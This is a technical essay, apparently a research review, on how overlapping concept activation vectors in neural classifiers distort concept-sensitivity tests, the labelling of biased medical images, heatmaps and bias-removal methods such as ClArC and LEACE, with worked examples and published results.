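Contaminated CAVs can also mislead people testing whether a network relies on a concept. The standard test is TCAV (testing with CAVs), from Kim and colleagues. For each image of a class, it moves the activation slightly along the CAV and checks whether the network's score for that class rises. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it rises.

The TCAV test counts only whether the score rises, not by how much, so even a slight overlap can produce the maximum result. If a network's score for a class depends on triangles but not on colour, moving along the true direction for red doesn't change the score, but moving along a fitted direction of w_red + 0.1 w_triangle raises it a little in every image. Red then gets a TCAV score of 1, the same as "triangle". Repeating the test with new samples doesn't reveal the error if red shapes are more often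 triangles in every sample. Such an overlap would explain why red falsely seemed to matter for "striped triangles" in the experiment by Nicolson and colleagues.

Nicolson and colleagues also found that the CAVs of colours often pointed away from one another, and concluded that the "red" CAV also means "not blue" and "not green". They think this happens because the network has encoded that an object can have only one colour. But fitting the CAVs could produce the same result on its own. If each image shows one object in one of three equally common colours, half of the non-red images are blue, and none of the red ones are. The "red" CAV is then w_red − ½ w_blue − ½ w_green, and any two colour CAVs have a cosine of −½ even if the network's own colour directions are orthogonal. By symmetry, a classifier with a penalty on large weights gives the same directions in this case.

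A CAV can also encode where a concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues fitted a CAV for dark borders around skin images and found that it relied mostly on the top edge. Its accuracy improved when they randomly flipped the example images, which suggests that the borders in the original examples were too often in the same place. The CAV still relied more on the top edge, though, so some of the asymmetry probably comes from the network.

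The running example also shows a limit of Nicolson and colleagues' formal definition of entanglement, which requires every activation with the second concept to score higher on the CAV than every activation without it. On the timestamp CAV (1, 0.4), an image with only a box scores 0.4 and one with only a timestamp scores 1, so the CAV doesn't count as entangled with boxes. It does count if tested only on images without timestamps, where a box scores 0.4 and an empty image 0. In their experiments, they compared cosines instead.

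### How large is a large cosine?

The cosine between two random directions in m dimensions averages zero, with a typical deviation of 1/√m. In a layer of 512 units, that deviation is about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.71 is far larger than chance would explain, unlike one of 0.05.

This baseline is too strict for most real layers, because activations don't spread evenly over all the dimensions. The vision transformer of Stevinson and colleagues mainly used 29 of its 384 dimensions, and cosines between random directions confined to those 29 would typically differ from zero by 0.19 rather than 0.05. A safer baseline is the cosines between CAVs fitted in the same layer to randomly chosen groups of images.

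The random groups should also reproduce how the real CAVs share examples. If two difference-in-means CAVs each compare a different random group of images with the same third random group, and all the groups are equally large, their cosine is about 0.5 however many dimensions the layer has. Neither CAV represents a concept, but both contain the random error in the third group's average. This effect is small when the concept is strong and there are many images. It is a greater risk for faint medical concepts with a few dozen examples each. The shared negative examples in the melanoma experiment of Nicolson and colleagues could have made opposite concepts look alike in this way.

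To summarize many cosines in one number, Erogullari and colleagues define the orthogonality of concept i among n concepts as

O_i = 1 − (1 / (n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(c_i, c_j)|,

where c_i is the CAV of concept i. A value of 1 means that the CAV is orthogonal to all the others, and 0 that it is parallel to all of them. With only the timestamp and the box, both concepts score 0.29. But averaging can hide a single bad pair. If the timestamp CAV had a cosine of 0.71 with the box CAV and a chance-level 0.035 with each of 40 other concepts, its orthogonality would be 0.95. The side effect on the box would be the same as before. Anyone worried about one particular sign of disease should therefore look at its own cosine with the bias concept.

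### The choice of inner product

A cosine also depends on how one measures angles in the layer, and a network's behaviour doesn't settle this. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a layer with activation h, followed by a linear layer with weights W. Replace h by Dh, where D is any invertible matrix, and W by WD⁻¹. The output is the same as before because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. But the cosine between two vectors u and v becomes

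uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) √(vᵀGv)), with G = DᵀD,

which can differ greatly from the original one. Cain applied such transformations to two small trained networks. The predictions stayed the same, while the cosines between the activations of different images changed by 0.13 on average in a network that reads handwritten digits and by 0.05 in one that classifies small photographs.

Whitening, a popular choice, rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction and no two units are correlated. Cain describes it as a way to fix the inner product. In the running example without brightness or noise, whitening gives the following cosines between the timestamp and the box.

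| Vectors | Ordinary cosine | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own directions | 0 | −0.42 |
| Patterns | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Filters | 0 | 0.42 |

Haufe and colleagues showed that filters and patterns coincide when the measurements are uncorrelated, so after whitening they are identical. The cosine between the two concepts' fitted directions then equals the correlation between their labels. But the network's own directions are no longer orthogonal. The two objects tend to appear together, so the activations vary less along the difference between w_T and w_B than along their sum. Whitening stretches the difference, which pushes the two directions apart.

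*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes using a causal inner product for language models, defined as one under which all causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary each freely without changing the other. A word's language and its gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A timestamp and a box are also causally separable, however often they occur together.

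In practice, researchers compute this inner product by whitening the vectors that the model uses to score possible next words. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does this for pairs of concepts and treats values near zero as a sign of approximate separability. But as the table above shows, separable concepts may not be orthogonal under this inner product if they are correlated in the data used for whitening. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the opposite objection, that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears almost everywhere, "even at places they should not". This is to be expected in spaces with thousands of dimensions, where unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway.

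*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the idea of concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Whether two concepts are orthogonal has a definite answer if only rotations leave a representation essentially unchanged, but the question is meaningless if every invertible transformation does.

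The ordinary cosine is still useful for bias removal. The usual methods subtract or penalize directions using the ordinary dot product, so the cosine between two vectors predicts how much an edit along one will change the readout along the other. This prediction applies to the concepts themselves only if the vectors represent them correctly.

### Why a cosine of zero is not enough

Researchers can force the cosines between CAVs to zero, for instance by penalizing overlap while fitting them. In the running example, one could keep the box CAV at (0.43, 1) and turn the timestamp CAV until the two are orthogonal, at (1, −0.43). Their cosine is then 0 and their orthogonality is 1. But the network's own direction for the box is (0, 1), so an image with only a box scores −0.43 on the new timestamp CAV, compared with 0.4 on the old one. The error changes sign and grows slightly because the new timestamp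 CAV is orthogonal to the box CAV rather than to the network's own box direction.

Two directions can also have zero overlap because opposite effects cancel out on average. Suppose timestamps in the left corner push the activation along (1, 1), timestamps in the right corner push it along (1, −1), and the second unit tracks boxes. If both corners are equally common, the timestamp CAV is (1, 0), which is orthogonal to the box direction. Yet every timestamp changes the box readout, raising it on the left and lowering it on the right. Fel and colleagues point out that real concepts can take up several dimensions or follow a curve, in which case a single direction can miss part of the concept.

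Two concepts can be correlated in the data even when their directions are correct and orthogonal. In the running example, the readouts along w_T and w_B have a correlation of 0.42 because the timestamp and the box tend to appear together. If an engineer removes w_T completely and then trains a new classifier on the same images, the classifier can use the box as a partial substitute for the timestamp.

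A more direct test is to change one concept at a time, for example by pasting a box into images without a timestamp and checking whether the timestamp readout changes. With the CAV (1, −0.43), the readout would fall by 0.43 in every image, even though the cosine is zero.

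## How do overlapping directions corrupt the labelling of biased data?

When the direction of a bias concept overlaps with that of another concept, some images without the bias get high bias scores, and annotators inspect them before images that contain it. Annotators who stop early then miss biased images, especially those without the other concept. The overlap can also cause heatmaps that mark where the bias lies in an image to highlight the wrong object. Researchers have observed both errors in trained networks. Bias scores still often rank images well, and it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from overlap.

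### The annotation procedure

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues labelled biased images mainly by clustering relevance heatmaps, which divide a network's output among the pixels (or units) that contributed to it. Their later framework in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* uses such clusters only as a starting point. Pahde and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. A person looks through clusters of images with unusual relevance patterns and marks those that share a bias concept, such as a ruler. All other images count as clean for now.
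2. A classifier learns to separate the activations of the marked images from the others, which gives a first CAV, h.
3. Each image x that still counts as clean gets a bias score s = h · a(x), where a(x) is its activation. A person inspects a fixed number of the highest-scoring images and corrects their labels.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the labels stop changing.
5. For each image with the bias, a heatmap shows which pixels contributed to the bias score.

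Step 3 covers only images that count as clean, so it can find biased images that earlier rounds missed, but it can't remove an image that someone marked by mistake at the start.

The starting set can be poor even without any overlap. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested bias-correction methods with true labels and with labels from clustered heatmaps. They used small datasets in which very few images broke the spurious correlation, and found that the clustering performed poorly with this imbalance and with complex features.

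### Clean images with high scores

In the running example, the difference-in-means CAV for timestamps was (1, 0.4), or (0.93, 0.37) when scaled to length 1. An image with a box but no timestamp has activation (0, 1) and scores 0.37. An image with only a faint timestamp, of strength 0.3, has activation (0.3, 0) and scores 0.28. The annotator therefore sees the image without a timestamp first.

This overlap would do no harm if every timestamp had full strength. A timestamp alone would then score 0.93, so every image with a timestamp would rank above every clean one. The ranking goes wrong only if the bias concept is sometimes faint or the activations are noisy.

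Suppose half of the 200 timestamps in our 1,000 images are faint, whether or not there is a box, and the first CAV came from images with clear timestamps.

| Image contains | Number of images | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear timestamp and box | 50 | 1.30 |
| Clear timestamp only | 50 | 0.93 |
| Faint timestamp and box | 50 | 0.65 |
| Box only | 80 | 0.37 |
| Faint timestamp only | 50 | 0.28 |
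| Neither | 720 | 0 |

An annotator who works down this list finds 150 images with timestamps and then 80 clean ones in a row. An annotator who stops during that run misses a quarter of the timestamps, all in images without a box. The AUROC of the ranking is still 0.975, because most clean images are at the bottom.

A filter, which is a different type of CAV, can avoid this error. Without noise, the least-squares filter for timestamps was (1, 0), which gives a box a score of zero. With the noise we added earlier, it was (1, 0.23), which on average still ranks the faint timestamp above the box. Even if the network stores the two concepts along overlapping directions, a filter can point far enough away from the box direction that boxes have little effect on its score, as long as there is little noise. Pahde and colleagues therefore use filters to rank images. A filter fitted for one concept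 can exclude the effect of another if the examples include enough images with only one of the two. *ICON decomposition* (2026) therefore goes too far, at least for detection, when it states that CAVs "cannot separate" a concept's own contribution from those of correlated concepts because they analyse one concept at a time.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found that clean images could score high for a bias in two trained networks. For the first network, they generated cartoon birds of two classes, put a green box beside a third of the class 0 birds and relabelled those images as class 1. They fitted a pattern CAV for the box using pairs of images that differed only in whether the box was there, so no correlation in these images could have tilted the CAV. Clean class 1 birds still scored notably high on it. The overlap is probably in the network, which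 had learned to associate both the box and class 1 features with the same label.

The second network classified skin lesions, and the bias concept was the reflection of a bright lamp. Among 500 random clean images, those that scored high showed pale skin or white patches. Bareeva and colleagues note that these features could matter for the diagnosis. The overlap here may arise because white patches look like reflections, whether or not the two occur together in the data.

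Filters in the same two networks detected the green box with 94% accuracy and the reflections with 98%. The test images could have included up to five clean ones for every biased one. At that ratio, these figures would be less impressive, because a detector that labelled every image clean would be 83% accurate. Still, a bias CAV can give some clean images high scores in a network where a filter classifies most images correctly.

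### How well bias scores find biased images

Pahde and colleagues tested retrieval on ISIC2019 (25,331 photographs of skin lesions), HyperKvasir (10,662 images from inside the digestive tract), and 28,878 chest X-rays from CheXpert. They also used PTB-XL, a collection of 21,837 heart recordings, to find and correct a bias, but they reported retrieval scores only for the images.

Some bias concepts, such as band-aids, rulers and pacemakers, were already in the data. Pahde and colleagues added others to one class in each dataset: a black surround (like the view through a microscope) in 20% of the melanomas, a timestamp in 10% of the diseased HyperKvasir images, and extra brightness in 10% of the X-rays with enlarged hearts. For several layers of each network, they fitted a filter with a support vector machine (a common linear classifier) and used it to rank unseen images. For comparison, they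 also ranked these images by the activation of the single neuron that worked best on a separate validation set.

They report AUROC and average precision. For each biased image in the ranking, average precision takes the share of biased images among those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of biased images in the whole set.

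| Bias concept | CAV | Best single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.86 |
| Ruler | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.65 |
| Microscope surround | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.54 |
| Timestamp | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.88 |
| Pacemaker | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
| Brightness | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.90 |

*AUROC / average precision in the last block of a ResNet50, from Pahde and colleagues.*

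These results are good, and the CAV clearly outperforms the best neuron for most concepts. This may be partly because many bias concepts are visually simple. In Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma classifier, CAVs for rulers, dark borders and dark corners reached accuracies of 80–90%, well above those for medical concepts.

The pacemaker is an exception. A single neuron scored higher than the CAV, and a neuron is also a direction in the layer's activation space. The layer therefore contained a better direction for pacemakers, so the CAV's lower score comes from how it was fitted, not from the network. The CAV may have picked up signs of an enlarged heart, which often occurs with a pacemaker, but overfitting to the training images could also explain the lower score. If enlarged hearts are the cause, they should appear unusually often in the clean X-rays with the highest bias scores, which could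 be checked.

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice between CAVs and neurons. In VGG16, average precision for pacemakers was 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 in the tenth. Early layers mostly respond to simple features such as edges, so the fourth layer probably didn't represent pacemakers well enough for any direction, even a disentangled one, to detect them.

For the timestamp in VGG16's last convolutional layer, the CAV had an AUROC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43, which shows why both measures are worth reporting. They can differ this much when the bias is rare. For example, if 20 clean images rank above all 30 biased ones and another 980 clean images rank below them, the AUROC is 0.98 and the average precision is 0.40. An annotator would have to reject 20 images before finding the first timestamp. The best neuron in that layer had an average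 precision of 0.83, so most of the CAV's shortfall again seems to come from how it was fitted.

Incorrect labels also affect these scores. Pahde and colleagues looked at some of the highest-scoring images labelled as clean. In the examples they show for rulers, pacemakers and skin markers, the image contained a bias concept that earlier annotators had missed. The ink in the skin-marker example is barely visible. The high-scoring "clean" HyperKvasir image contained a natural mark similar to the inserted timestamp. The retrieval scores count such images as errors, so they understate how well the method works. Pahde and colleagues give examples but no count, so the size of this effect is unknown.

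The way the labels were made could also make the results look too good. The band-aid and ruler labels came from an earlier project, which Pahde and colleagues say labelled images by clustering heatmaps. If those labels mostly cover images in which the network responds strongly to the object, testing the ranking against them can't show how many faint cases it misses.

A classifier can also detect what tends to appear alongside a bias concept instead of the concept itself. Bareeva and colleagues pasted band-aids into clean skin images and compared the resulting change in activation with a pattern fitted to real band-aid images. In an EfficientNet, another image classifier, the average cosine between the two was −0.08, yet a filter in the same network detected real band-aid images with 96% accuracy. A pasted band-aid may affect the network differently from a real one. The classifier may also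 be partly detecting children's skin, since many of the real images come from a study of children. If so, it would be less reliable for a band-aid on an adult, and a test on images from the same archive would be unlikely to reveal this.

### Why refitting may not help

In the annotation procedure, each round of inspection should improve the CAV. But if the annotators mainly find images that contain both concepts, the next CAV will keep or even increase the overlap.

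Of the 150 timestamped images the annotator found before stopping, 100 (67%) also have a box, compared with 50% of all timestamped images. The 50 timestamped images the annotator missed are now labelled clean. The first CAV was (1, 0.4). If we recompute the difference in means with the new labels and scale its first entry to 1, the CAV is (1, 0.76). With correct labels for all 1,000 images, it would be (1, 0.62). Part of the increase from 0.4 to 0.76 comes from including faint timestamps, which lower the average strength of the timestamp signal, and the rest comes from the missing labels. In the next round, the 80 images with only a box are at the top of the list of images labelled clean, further ahead of the images with faint timestamps than before. The annotator finds no timestamps among these 80 and changes no labels, so the procedure stops.

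The annotator can also break this cycle by inspecting another 50 images after the boxes, which uncovers all the missing timestamps. A support vector machine might also need less correction than a difference in means, because it depends mostly on the images that are hardest to classify. Images with a box that are confirmed clean are useful counterexamples for it, if the CAV's training set includes them.

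This feedback loop is inferred and has not been shown experimentally. Pahde and colleagues measured retrieval scores using CAVs fitted to existing labels, so the scores don't show whether the CAV gets better or worse over successive rounds.

The closest evidence comes from Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*. They fitted CAVs for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, in a ResNet50. For each kind, they collected 50 images that the CAV wrongly classified as containing the object. They then fitted a second CAV with these mistakes as the positive examples, so its training set contained no image of the object. On new images, half of which contained the object, the second CAVs averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first ones and 50% for guessing.

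The two CAVs for an object had an average cosine of 0.62. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary CAVs get much of their accuracy from correlated features, such as the road under a car. The accuracies are better evidence for this than the cosine is, because both CAVs used the same negative images, which can by itself make two vectors similar, and the images in the second positive set had all scored high on the first CAV.

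A human annotator would reject all 50 of those mistakes, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the annotation procedure. But it does show that accuracy is a poor warning sign of drift. If a CAV drifted from cars towards roads over several rounds, its accuracy on ordinary photographs might fall by only a few points.

### Heatmaps that highlight the wrong object

To locate a bias, Pahde and colleagues explain the bias score the way they would explain a classifier's output. The score is a sum in which unit i contributes h_i a_i(x). Layer-wise relevance propagation passes each contribution back through the network, dividing it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. They then threshold the resulting heatmap to get a mask.

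If the CAV overlaps with another concept, part of the score comes from that concept's pixels. In the running example, when an image has a clear timestamp and a box, the timestamp contributes 0.93 to the score and the box contributes 0.37. If the heatmap assigns each contribution to the object that produced it, the box receives 29% of the relevance. With a faint timestamp, the box's share is 57%, and the brightest part of the heatmap could be the box instead of the timestamp.

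Erogullari and colleagues observed this error in the portrait experiment behind the example. The heatmap for their ordinary timestamp CAV highlighted the white box as well as the timestamp, while a CAV they had made orthogonal to the others put more of its relevance on the timestamp. In unaltered portraits, "blond hair" and "necktie" rarely occur together, and the CAV for each gave negative relevance to the region showing the other. The researchers take this to mean that the model uses one as a sign that the other is absent. But the heatmaps show what the fitted CAVs respond to, and these CAVs would behave this way even if the network kept the two concepts separate.

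The heatmaps of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show similar errors for ordinary objects. Their CAV for cars responded to wheels and road, and the one for buildings often responded to an upper corner of the picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. When Bareeva and colleagues used heatmaps to cut bias concepts out of skin images, they first sorted the heatmaps by hand and discarded those that highlighted unrelated regions, but they don't report how many.

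Pahde and colleagues measured localization for the two inserted objects whose true positions they knew. They report the share of relevance that falls inside the true region and the overlap between the computed and true masks, calculated as the area both cover divided by the area at least one covers. In the ResNet50 layer with the highest share for the timestamp, 74% of the relevance fell on the timestamp and the mask overlap was 0.65. For the microscope surround, the share was at most 55% and the overlap at most 0.16 across all layers of both networks.

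The mask overlap for the surround is low mainly because the heatmaps highlight the edge of the circle rather than the whole black area. The edge is presumably enough for the network to recognize the surround. A mask can't cover an area that the network doesn't use, however well its concepts are separated, so entanglement is not the main cause of the low overlap. This doesn't explain the other 45% of the relevance, which fell outside the true region. The two measures can't show whether it fell just across the edge, which would be harmless, or on the lesion, which could be a sign of entanglement.

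The best layer for localization also differs from the best one for retrieval. In VGG16, the fourth convolutional layer was best at retrieving images with timestamps, with an average precision of 0.85, but it put only 18% of the relevance on the timestamp. The tenth layer put 53% there, but its average precision was 0.74. Someone who used one layer for both tasks could easily mistake the resulting errors for entanglement.

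Errors in the masks affect the later steps that use them. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues used such masks to cut out bias concepts and paste them into other images, which they used to test the corrected models. They also used the masks to train models to ignore the marked regions. If a mask includes part of a lesion, the training penalizes the model for using that part, and the lesion tissue is also pasted into the test images.

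### How much of the harm comes from overlap

The retrieval scores measure the total error from all causes. Isolating the effect of overlap would require varying the overlap while keeping the layer, labels and bias concept the same. Nicolson and colleagues came closest with their three versions of the link between red and triangles, but they measured how the link distorted sensitivity tests, not how well the CAVs found images.

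The portrait data of Erogullari and colleagues would suit such an experiment. One could leave the timestamps unchanged, vary how often a box appears beside them, and count how many timestamps an annotator finds after inspecting a fixed number of images. The counts should be separate for images with and without a box because, if the argument is right, most missed timestamps will be in images without one.

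## What else is lost when a bias is removed along an overlapping direction?

If a bias direction overlaps with a valid concept, removing the bias weakens the network's evidence for that concept. The removal can also make the bias count as evidence against the concept. In experiments, removal sometimes does no damage and at worst leaves a network that gives every image the same answer. Retraining can restore the weakened evidence, but the bias may still count against the concept. If the bias and the concept always occur together in the data, no one can tell from the data how to remove one and keep the other.

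### Removal by projection

The simplest way to remove a concept from an activation h is to subtract the part of h that lies along the concept's CAV. With v as the CAV scaled to length 1, this gives

h′ = h − (v · h) v.

In the running example, the network represents the timestamp along (1, 0) and the box along (0, 1), but the fitted timestamp CAV is (1, 0.4). Suppose the timestamp is the bias and the box is something the network should detect, like a sign of disease.

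An image with only a box has the activation (0, 1), which the projection changes to (−0.34, 0.86). The box signal loses 14% of its strength, and the image gets a negative timestamp signal. An image with only a timestamp ends up at (0.14, −0.34). An image with both goes from (1, 1) to (−0.21, 0.52) and loses almost half of its box signal.

The effect on the prediction depends on the later layers. If the disease score is the sum of the two numbers, a box alone now scores 0.52 instead of 1, and a box with a timestamp scores 0.31 instead of 2, so the same sign of disease counts for less when there is a timestamp. If the score uses only the second number, the projection introduces a timestamp bias that the network didn't have before, because a timestamp alone now lowers the score from 0 to −0.34.

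### The ClArC methods

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use a CAV to correct a trained network. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) edits the activations during prediction, without retraining. Clean images may have an average value along v that isn't zero, so P-ClArC moves every image to that average:

h′ = h − v (v · (h − z)),

where z is the average activation of images without the bias. In the running example, z is (0, 0.1), which changes the results above by less than 0.04. Bareeva and colleagues point out that the method assumes all other concepts are orthogonal to v, so that clean images don't vary along it. If they do vary, P-ClArC erases that variation.

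Right-Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) trains the network a little further, with a penalty added to the usual loss:

loss = classification loss + λ (∇f(h) · v)².

The gradient ∇f(h) measures how much the output f would change if each unit's activation rose slightly. Its dot product with v is therefore the change in the output along the bias direction, which the penalty pushes towards zero. Pahde and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, λ, on a validation set, because a high value overcorrects and a low one may do nothing.

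In the running example, let the score be a weighted sum of the two units. The gradient is then just the list of weights, and a strong penalty forces it to be orthogonal to the CAV, which leaves only multiples of (−0.4, 1). Training can pick the multiple that gives a box alone a score of 1 again. But a timestamp alone then scores −0.4. Retraining has restored the weakened evidence, while the timestamp still counts against the box. (This assumes that the earlier layers stay fixed. If they change too, the two concepts may move.)

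Reactive ClArC applies the projection only to images that meet a condition, such as a detector finding the bias or the network predicting a class linked to it.

### Accuracy before and after correction

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues corrected networks that had each been trained with the black surround, the timestamp or the extra brightness inserted as a bias. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and on test images of all classes with the bias inserted. For comparison, they included Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which uses no CAV and penalizes the network for responding to pixels that a mask marks as the bias.

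| Method | Surround | Timestamp | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.44 |
| RRR with true masks | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.97 / 0.82 | – |
| RR-ClArC | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| P-ClArC | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

*Accuracy of a ResNet50 on clean images / on images with the bias inserted, from Pahde and colleagues.*

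Plain projection (P-ClArC) lowers accuracy on clean images by 5 to 14 percentage points, and the reactive version avoids this loss. The loss was larger in VGG16, where accuracy on clean skin photographs fell from 0.85 to 0.42 with plain projection but only to 0.84 with the reactive version. The general claim that corrected models stay accurate on clean images therefore doesn't hold for plain projection. RR-ClArC gave the best results in the ResNet50, presumably because training lets the network rely more on other evidence.

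Pahde and colleagues attribute the losses to collateral damage. They are probably right, but the later layers also received edited activations unlike those in training, which could lower accuracy even without overlap. In five of the six combinations of network and bias, P-ClArC left the network more accurate on biased images than on clean ones. Perhaps the projection removed valid evidence of disease, and what remained of the bias partly made up for it.

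Projection doesn't always lower clean accuracy. In heart recordings where the inserted bias was a second of constant noise in one channel, P-ClArC kept clean accuracy at 0.96 and cut false alarms in biased recordings from 43% to 2%. Such noise probably resembles nothing a heart produces, so its direction may overlap little with those of valid signs. In a vision transformer, P-ClArC also left clean accuracy unchanged, but it hardly corrected the bias, raising accuracy on skin photographs with the surround only from 0.27 to 0.30.

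The experiments also tested whether inaccurate masks make a correction less effective. With either true masks or masks computed from a CAV, RRR reached an accuracy of 0.73 in VGG16 on images with the surround, although the computed masks covered little of the surround. In ResNet50, accuracy was 0.43 with the computed masks and 0.51 with the true ones.

### What reactive correction leaves damaged

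Reactive correction largely preserves accuracy on clean images because it changes an image only when it detects the bias. On images with the bias, it does about as well as plain projection, as the table shows. In the running example, an image with both objects still loses almost half of its box signal. In the pacemaker case, the correction would affect patients with pacemakers, many of whom also have an enlarged heart.

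Bareeva and colleagues tested reactive correction on the cartoon birds described earlier, where the network had learned to associate a green box with class 1. Plain projection in a ResNet18 lowered accuracy on clean birds from 98.8% to 40.1%. Correcting only the birds the network assigned to class 1 was no better, because these included the clean class 1 birds, whose activations overlap with the box's direction. Correcting only birds for which a detector found a box kept clean accuracy at 97.6%. On birds with a box, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 100% with plain projection and to 97.0% with the detector.

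These last two figures could come from a network that calls every bird class 0. Bareeva and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine, for each class, how many of its members the network finds and how often it is right when it names that class. If 40.1% of the clean birds are in class 0 and the network calls them all class 0, the F1 score is 57.2% for class 0 and zero for class 1, which average to 28.6%, exactly the reported score. The scores for birds with a box imply that all of them belonged to class 0, so the same network would get every one right. The reactive version may therefore have learned nothing about birds beside boxes, and only a test with class 1 birds beside boxes could show whether it had.

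Plain projection did similar damage to an EfficientNet when used to remove the directions for band-aids, skin markers and reflections in skin photographs. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 51.5% and F1 from 82.0% to 8.5%, matching the scores of a network that gives every lesion the most common of the eight diagnoses. Reactive correction, applied only when a bias was detected and the class was linked to it, kept accuracy at 84.4%. The damage also grows as more directions are removed. After Bareeva and colleagues removed ten biases from a network that sorted birds into ten classes, its accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 3.6%, below chance.

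The detector can also miss the bias. When every skin photograph had a pasted reflection, an uncorrected VGG16 was 20.1% accurate. Plain projection raised this to 56.8%, but the reactive version with both conditions raised it to only 27.4%.

### Probes that use task features

Bareeva and colleagues used patterns, but other removal methods use filters. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a filter can damage the task even under ideal conditions, where the network stores the concept and the task in separate units and the concept's units alone are enough to classify it perfectly.

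Their proof concerns classifiers that maximize the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose a classifier uses only the concept's units, but the task's units also differ between the nearest examples with the concept and those without it. Giving the task's units a small weight then widens the margin by moving these examples further from the boundary, though it doesn't improve accuracy. Training therefore gives those units some weight, and projecting along the resulting weight vector mixes the concept into them, as in the running example.

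Kumar and colleagues studied iterative nullspace projection, which trains a classifier for the concept, projects out its weight vector and repeats. They applied it to text classifiers trained not to use the concept. A good removal method should leave the performance of such classifiers unchanged. One task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the task label and the concept label were correlated, repeated projection continued until the classifier performed no better than chance. In an artificial task, the same happened even without a correlation, though more slowly.

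Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In the artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be removed was sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop after several rounds of projection. By then, the removal had made an unbiased classifier biased, and changing the length of a sentence changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

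The total loss of task information is partly due to the number of projections, since each one removes another direction. A ClArC correction for a single bias removes only one direction, so the early mixing is the more relevant result for CAVs. The mixing also undermines a common test of whether a network uses a concept, which is to remove the concept and see whether accuracy drops. Here accuracy dropped even though the classifiers didn't use the removed concept.

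### Erasing a concept with the least change

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, gives a formula that removes a concept in one step. Afterwards, the average activation is the same with and without the concept, so no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. This guarantee is exact for the data used to fit the formula but only approximate for new data. Of all linear edits with this guarantee, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

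For a yes-or-no concept, the formula amounts to

h′ = h − c (w · (h − μ)) / (w · c),

where c is the pattern, w is the least-squares filter and μ is the average activation of all images. LEACE thus uses the filter to read how strongly the concept is present and the pattern to decide what to subtract. In the running example, the filter (1, 0) reads the timestamp without being affected by the box. Subtracting along the pattern (1, 0.4) then sets the first number to 0.2 in every image, so the timestamp signal is completely gone from that unit. A box still adds exactly 1 to the second number, but a timestamp now lowers it by 0.4.

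This shift is unavoidable if the averages have to match. Boxes are more common in images with a timestamp, so an accurate box score would be 0.4 higher on average for those images, and a linear classifier could use the difference to guess whether an image has a timestamp. To remove the difference, LEACE has to lower the score of every timestamped image by 0.4.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved the general result. If a label and a concept are correlated, no linear score can meet all of these conditions:

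- its average is the same with and without the concept;
- among images with the same label, its average doesn't depend on the concept;
- its average differs between the labels.

The trade-off affects every linear method that equalizes the averages, including projection along a difference-in-means CAV.

They tested the effect of erasure on 19,237 chest X-rays, using activations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays. The label was a collapsed lung, and the erased concept was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a newly trained linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Treated collapsed lungs were easier to detect than untreated ones before the erasure and harder to detect afterwards, as expected from the negative shift.

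The AUROC of a small nonlinear network fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897. But nonlinear classifiers could also still detect the tube after the erasure, with an AUROC of 0.771 given the diagnosis, compared with 0.870 before. The guarantee therefore gives limited protection in the middle of a deep network, because the later layers are nonlinear and could learn to use the bias again if someone retrains them.

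Knowing each image's true concept label doesn't help with this. One version of *LEACE* uses the true labels to subtract the concept's average effect. He et al. tested the same kind of subtraction in a method proposed for medical images. Among images with the same diagnosis, it raised a nonlinear classifier's AUROC for detecting the tube by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original activations. Shifting every image's activation by an amount that depends on its label can add information about that label to the activation.

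### Methods that protect the task

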